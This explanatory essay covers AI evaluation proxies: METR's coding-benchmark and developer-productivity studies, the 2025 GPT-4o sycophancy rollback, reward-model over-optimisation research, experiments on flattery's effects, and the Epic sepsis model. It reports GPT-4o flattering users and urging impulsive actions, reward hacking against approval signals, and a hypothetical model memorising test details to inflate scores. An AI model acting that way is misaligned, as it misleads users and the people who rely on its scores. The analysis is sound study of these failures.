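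METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also judged old issues without their usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. Much stronger models have come out since. In METR's data, maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

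### Tests that are both too strict and too lenient

OpenAI found that some tests reject good patches, and METR found that some accept bad ones. These findings are compatible, partly because each organisation looked where the kind of error it found was likely to appear. OpenAI's first audit began with tasks that a model kept failing, while METR mostly reviewed patches that had passed.

METR had maintainers look at 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This may still be compatible with OpenAI's count of 82 flawed tasks, because METR did not choose the patches at random, one in 27 is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%, and a patch can be wrong even when the tests are unfair.

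The two kinds of error can offset each other in a score. Let q be the share of tasks for which a model writes an acceptable patch. If the tests reject a share s of the acceptable patches and accept a share l of the unacceptable ones, then

score = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)l

Suppose a model writes acceptable patches for 60 tasks out of 100. The tests reject 9 of those 60 and accept 9 of the other 40. The score is 60%, which is correct even though the tests graded 18 patches wrongly. Now suppose a newer model is no better at programming but has memorized the function names that the 9 strict tests require. Its score rises to 69%, while the number of acceptable patches stays at 60. Correcting only the 9 strict tests would also raise the original model's score to 69%. An audit of only the failed patches can therefore fix grading errors and still make the scores less accurate.

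### Developers working with and without AI

SWE-bench tests a model working alone, but most programmers in 2025 used AI as an assistant. METR ran a randomised trial to measure whether this made developers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided, with equal odds, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. The developers recorded how long they worked on each task, including any changes that reviewers requested.

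The effect of AI is the relative change in average time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. At the time, the best models could solve about 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

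A benchmark score and a measured slowdown can both be accurate because they measure different things. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had high standards, and someone had to check whatever the AI wrote. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it. They warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The most durable finding may be that the developers misjudged how AI affected their own work, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them.

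METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider the results unreliable. Many developers now disliked working without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

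Holding back tasks in this way biases the result. Imagine ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. If AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, it reduces the total by 25%. If a developer withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps, the reduction for the remaining seven is only 14%. Some developers also worked on something else while AI agents were running, so it was unclear how many hours to count.

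The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) thinks the true speedup was probably larger, and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes social media posts that presented an 18% productivity boost as the study's finding. That figure came from the ten returning developers, its confidence interval included no effect, and the researchers themselves considered the study compromised.

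METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has since given all participants the same task. In this pilot from November, they had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because there was only one task, participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI, but the result applies only to that task. It also compares two models rather than work with and without AI.

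### Grading more than the tests

Some newer coding benchmarks grade patches partly by the standards of the people who would maintain the code. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote the grading criteria. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score. The criteria cover design as well as whether the code works, and some require the model to infer what a user would want. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should fix both.

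The same models scored much lower on an earlier version of FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro. The table's SWE-Bench Pro figures come from R&D World, and its FrontierCode figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode, earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 5.7% |

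The three models rank in the same order on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode, as expected from Hardt's argument about benchmarks, but the ratios between their scores are much larger on FrontierCode. Fable 5 scored about 1.4 times as high as GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro and five times as high on FrontierCode. A buyer would have picked the same model using either benchmark, but might have formed very different expectations of how much better it would be than the others.

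FrontierCode 2.0 has harder tasks and stricter criteria. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Anthropic released the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 in November, too late for this comparison. The scores combine many criteria, so they are not the share of patches that a project would merge. They also depend on the judgement of the developers who wrote those criteria, and METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

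Keeping tasks private is another way to deal with contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built from private code that the company licensed from businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8%. Eight combinations of model and software made 80 attempts each, but there were only ten different tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do on other companies' code. Private tasks also make it harder for outsiders to check for the flaws that OpenAI found in the public benchmarks.

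Recent reports from users are mixed. According to The Decoder, the payment company Stripe says Claude Fable 5 took one day to complete a software migration that would have taken a team more than two months. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

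## The 2025 GPT-4o update: what happened when user approval was optimised

No software test can check whether a chatbot has replied well to a worried user, or to most other requests, so developers rely partly on whether people like the replies. In April 2025, OpenAI added this kind of approval to the training of GPT-4o, then its most widely used model, and withdrew the updated model within days.

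OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree with people sycophancy. By Sunday, early feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

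OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer second report, which he compared to a good engineering review after an outage (Willison, 2025).

### Training and testing the update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weight of each signal shapes how the trained model behaves.

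The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, such as retraining the model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from rewarding user approval.

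Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

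The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so user approval was part of both the training reward and the test. An answer that won approval without deserving it would have raised the reward and improved the test results. Similarly, the COVID-19 models passed their tests because the shortcut in their training images was also in the test images.

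### Why optimising a proxy can break it

User approval may be a reasonable guide to quality until someone trains a model to increase it, whereas medical spending was a poor measure of patients' needs even before anyone built a model to predict it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of good answers and 40% of poor ones, and that half of a model's answers are good. Its approval rate is 60%, and the records would show that approval predicts quality. Suppose also that flattery adds 15 percentage points to the approval of any answer, but that the model rarely flatters users. Training can then raise approval by making more answers good or by making more of them flattering, and flattery is probably easier to learn. If every answer becomes flattering and the share of good ones falls to 40%, the approval rate rises to 71%.

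This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about British monetary policy in 1975. The same concern applies to coding tests that AI companies compete on. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can make a proxy fail in this way.

Selection on noise, called regressional, happens whenever a proxy is imperfect. Part of a very high score usually comes from luck or something irrelevant. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

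A proxy can fail at extreme values because selection pushes cases outside the range in which people had seen it track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for. A formula that relates these readings to storm damage may work well for ordinary winds and fail for the worst ones.

Mistaken beliefs about causes are a problem when someone tries to change a proxy instead of only using it to select. A teacher who alters students' grades raises them without teaching the students anything. Less obviously, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise scores on two different tests and weaken the correlation between them.

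The fourth mechanism, gaming, requires another party with its own aims. In the standard example, a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

The first three are easy to imagine in a chatbot. Users give some thumbs-ups by accident. A reward signal learned from mildly warm answers may rate lavish praise far too highly. Praise may also accompany good answers because thoughtful questions tend to receive both, in which case adding praise to other answers will not improve them. OpenAI's reports do not contain the data needed to tell which mattered most.

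*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category in the fourfold division is too broad to be useful, and that selection on noise does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original discussion. The objection about noise has some merit, because ordinary noise makes gains smaller than they look without turning them into losses.

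### How much of a selected gain is real

Let G be the true quality of an answer and Z be random noise that is independent of it. The proxy is M = G + Z. If G and Z are both normally distributed with mean zero, the average quality of answers with a proxy score of m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a slightly more general version. When quality and noise have equal variance, each supplies on average half of any high score, so the real gain from selecting an answer for its score is on average half the apparent gain.

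For example, suppose that quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and that someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers. That answer will score about 4.6 on average, but its true quality will average only about 2.3. Choosing by true quality would give an average quality of about 3.2, and choosing at random would give 0. The noisy score is still well worth using, but anyone who read it as true quality would expect twice the improvement they got.

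*Embedded Agency* describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics provides a correction. If the noise is the same for every answer, the correction halves every score, which fixes the forecast but doesn't change the choice. If the noise varies between answers, the correction may also change the choice. For example, an answer that scores 4 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected quality of 1, while one that scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5.

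Under these assumptions, more selection always brings more true quality. Optimisation that makes a model worse must involve something else.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences usually build a reward model first. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then optimise the chatbot's responses against these predictions. Gao and colleagues wanted to find the point at which this stops helping, but they would have needed a very large number of human judgements. They replaced the people with a second reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

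The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for those responses.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite, so the language model itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change the language model. Gao and colleagues measured how far either method had moved from the original distribution of responses with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined as

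KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability of response x after optimisation and Q(x) its probability before. The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they fitted a simple curve to the gold score for each method. The peaks and zeros in the table follow from the curves by calculus.

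| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at which the gain peaks | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

The constants α and β differ for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later turns down. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion responses, so in practice best-of-n sampling rarely goes that far. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

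Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence for the curve, at least in this setting. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same score, so the same divergence in nats does not mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

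Larger proxy models gave higher peaks in the true score. For reinforcement learning, this improvement came from a smaller β, while α barely depended on the proxy's size. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the benefit of optimisation but hardly changed the divergence at which the true score peaked. Penalising divergence, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

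They attribute the eventual decline mainly to extreme values. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is better at any length. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The loss from selecting on noise would remain.

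This experiment leaves out one possible cause of the GPT-4o problem. It treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so the only errors were in how well the proxies had learned them. Gao and colleagues list the gap between people's labels and what people want as a separate source of over-optimisation, which they did not study. If users rate flattery more highly, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward flattery too. More ratings of the same kind would improve the model's predictions of approval but would not bring approval any closer to users' interests.

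### Later work on over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in some newer methods, even though they train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the truth. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

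Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model where the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and it provides no information about the quality of any others. The best of N such draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. If all the compared responses are possible answers to the prompt, the gain from a divergence budget of K therefore cannot exceed

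σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Allowing more divergence than the logarithm of the amount of data brings no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation. Adding data also has quickly diminishing returns, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 10%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so in this case it fits almost as well as its square root. There is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but this experiment also used a model in place of people.

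These calculations depend heavily on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when large errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the probability that a response scores above t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. A model could behave exactly as before 99% of the time and give a response scoring above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average score would rise by about 15, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Giving a response scoring above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 responses would raise the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the first change would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

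If the extreme scores are errors by the reward model, the responses that receive them may be no better than the original ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average score with almost no divergence and no real improvement, so a penalty on divergence cannot rule this out. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines the effect of over-optimisation. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

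Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also used a search algorithm to look for text with unusually high scores. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so it was a poor way to exploit the reward model. They could not search all possible text, and future reward models may be different.

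These results do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed, independent errors should not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. In their example, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact for every response except those within one unit of average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but selecting responses with extremely high scores would still yield almost entirely ordinary ones with large errors, because truly exceptional responses are much rarer.

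### How flattery affects people

Optimising for approval rewards flattery only if people prefer to be flattered, and several recent experiments have tested whether they do. In the most prominent, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

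In their live experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them, but this awareness may not protect them much. In another experiment, participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

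Other experiments have found similar effects. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people discussing politics preferred chatbots that agreed with them and considered those chatbots unbiased. Afterwards, their views were more extreme and they were more certain of them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot's default behaviour made people trying to discover a hidden rule about numbers less likely to find it and more confident in their answers. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs during problem-solving tasks.

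Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) came to a more reassuring conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans a variety of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, some then chatted with an AI, and all then made their decisions. The standard chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. A version instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with no chat.

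Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something from the chatbot's facts and arguments while allowing for the flattery they expect. On questions with a correct answer, the standard chatbot improved accuracy. Their experiment has an important advantage over that of Cheng and colleagues, which compared affirming with disapproving advice but had no group that received none. Cheng and colleagues therefore showed that the two kinds of advice have different effects, but not that people would have been better off without a chatbot. However, how people allocate small sums in an experiment may be a poor guide to how they respond to advice about a quarrel with a friend.

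The two experiments also seem to conflict on what users like. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. But their standard chatbot was already fairly flattering, whereas the comparison chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study expressed disapproval of what the user had done. Approval may rise with flattery up to a point and then fall. If so, a developer who optimised approval accurately would avoid the excesses of the April update but still produce a moderately sycophantic model.

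### The case for approval, and OpenAI's changes

OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, and points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Research gives this view some support, since a noisy proxy still improves selection, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues the true score rose before it fell. Ignoring users would also remove one of the few signs that an answer did not help. These are reasons to give approval a limited weight in training and to check the result with some other measure, but not to rely on approval again when deciding whether to launch.

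In its first report, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may filter out flattery that soon becomes tiresome, but probably not all flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. Over those weeks, participants became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they grew less satisfied with their real social interactions. When offered several styles of response, a majority chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. OpenAI's plan to let users choose among several default personalities could therefore leave much of the flattery in place.

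The changes to testing in the second report address the failure more directly. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a model before general release. Under these rules, the testers' unease in April might have delayed the update. However, a sycophancy test is also a proxy, and it will be most informative if developers do not train their models to pass it.

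## The Epic sepsis model: accuracy on records and usefulness on the ward

OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on live users before launching it, but developers of medical prediction models usually test them on stored patient records, which cannot show how doctors and nurses will respond to a prediction. One such model, an alarm for sepsis, is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care.

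Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Prompt antibiotics and intravenous fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise in its early stages. Epic Systems makes the record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model for that software. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model uses what staff have entered in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff.

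Epic built the first version of its sepsis model, a logistic regression, from the records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. One of the model's inputs is whether the patient has had antibiotics. Hundreds of hospitals installed it before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test. Epic told customers that the model's AUC was 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

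### The validation at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at University of Michigan hospitals, which had supplied none of Epic's development data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's figures. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

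The model flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. If they had reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would occur within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, Healthcare Innovation reported.

Wong and colleagues also checked which patients had received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics by then. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table approximately.

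| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

Doctors gave timely antibiotics in about two thirds of the sepsis cases, while the model flagged one third. Of the roughly 867 patients who did not get timely antibiotics, the model flagged 183, or about 21%. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, wrote that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, but 7% is 183 divided by all 2,552 cases. Still, the hospital would have received alerts about 38 patients for each of those 183.

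The two sides had also defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A model trained on Epic's label learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and it has no examples of cases they miss.

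Accuracy also depends on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which looked for reasons the model worked better in some than in others. Conditions within one hospital can change too. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the new patients may have made the model less accurate, but even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

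### Predictions made after doctors had acted

An alert is most useful if it arrives before anyone suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how often the model's alerts did this, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test that helps assess how severe an infection is) as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

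They then scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When only its earliest predictions were counted, the model did no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect what clinicians already suspect, which would be a form of leakage. If a doctor orders antibiotics and the score rises as a result, the prediction will look good in the records, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

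The inputs probably don't explain the whole drop, because less information of every kind is available early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the loss might have occurred even without inputs that reflect clinicians' suspicions. The scoring method may also have contributed, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5, so patients without sepsis probably had more chances to reach a high score. These findings weaken the claim that the model was mainly copying doctors, though they don't make the early alerts useful.

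Other researchers found similar problems with timing. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments, where it flagged 14.7% of sepsis cases with a median warning time of zero minutes. The usual criteria for the onset of sepsis are also late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. A model that predicted this onset five hours ahead would still give its warning two hours after the clinicians' average choice.

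News reports made the results harder to interpret. Becker's Hospital Review took the AUC of 0.87 to mean that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. An AUC measures how often a model gives a higher score to a patient with the condition than to a patient without it. At the threshold Michigan used, the same predictions identified 79% of sepsis cases, and 84% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

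### Epic's reply and its revised model

Epic objected in 2021 that Wong and colleagues had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the 67% missed at the study's threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC does not depend on it.

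Epic also argued that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This argument is stronger, because an alarm is meant to catch those patients. The model's false alarms also have to be compared with those from whatever a hospital would use instead. Many hospitals screen for sepsis with simple rules about temperature, heart rate and similar signs. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's nursing director said that its model flagged 27% fewer patients than one common set of rules while detecting more cases.

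In 2022 Epic released a second version of the model. It combines many decision trees and uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that the 2021 results did not reflect the new version's performance. The study by Kamran and colleagues also used the first version. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health-care organisations were still using that version.

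### A randomised trial of the alarm

The best evidence in favour of the first version comes from a trial that randomised patients to have their alerts shown or hidden. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which ran from August to December 2019 in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland. For 285 patients, an alert put a flag in the electronic record and notified the department's pharmacist. Another 313 received standard care, with their alerts hidden.

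The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The two groups received antibiotics and fluids at similar rates, so the faster treatment did not come from giving more people antibiotics. Tarabichi told Case Western Reserve University that earlier studies had assessed the score in isolation rather than as hospitals would use it.

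This was a small trial at one hospital, and the evidence for faster antibiotics was fairly weak (p = 0.039). It tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it cannot show what the flag would have achieved alone. The model may also have been more accurate in Cleveland than in Michigan. A later comparison of four health systems, including these two, found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 for the model's first version.

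Even so, the trial is compatible with the poor results in Michigan, because accuracy is only one of the things that determine how many patients an alarm helps. If n patients have sepsis, the number treated sooner is

n × s × u × r

where s is the share of cases the model flags, u is the share of flagged cases that staff have not already begun to treat, and r is the share of those alerts that lead to earlier treatment. A test set gives an estimate of s. Estimating u requires records of when staff acted, and nobody can learn r without showing the alerts to someone.

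Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with sepsis. The first hospital's model flags only 40 of them, but staff have not yet noticed the sepsis in 20 of these, and a pharmacist who receives the alerts gets treatment started early for 16. The second hospital's model is more accurate and flags 90, but staff are already treating 81 of these, and busy doctors respond to only 3 of the other 9 alerts. The less accurate model therefore helps 13 more patients than the more accurate one, 16 compared with 3. A full comparison would also subtract the harm from false alarms, such as needless antibiotics and time taken from other patients.
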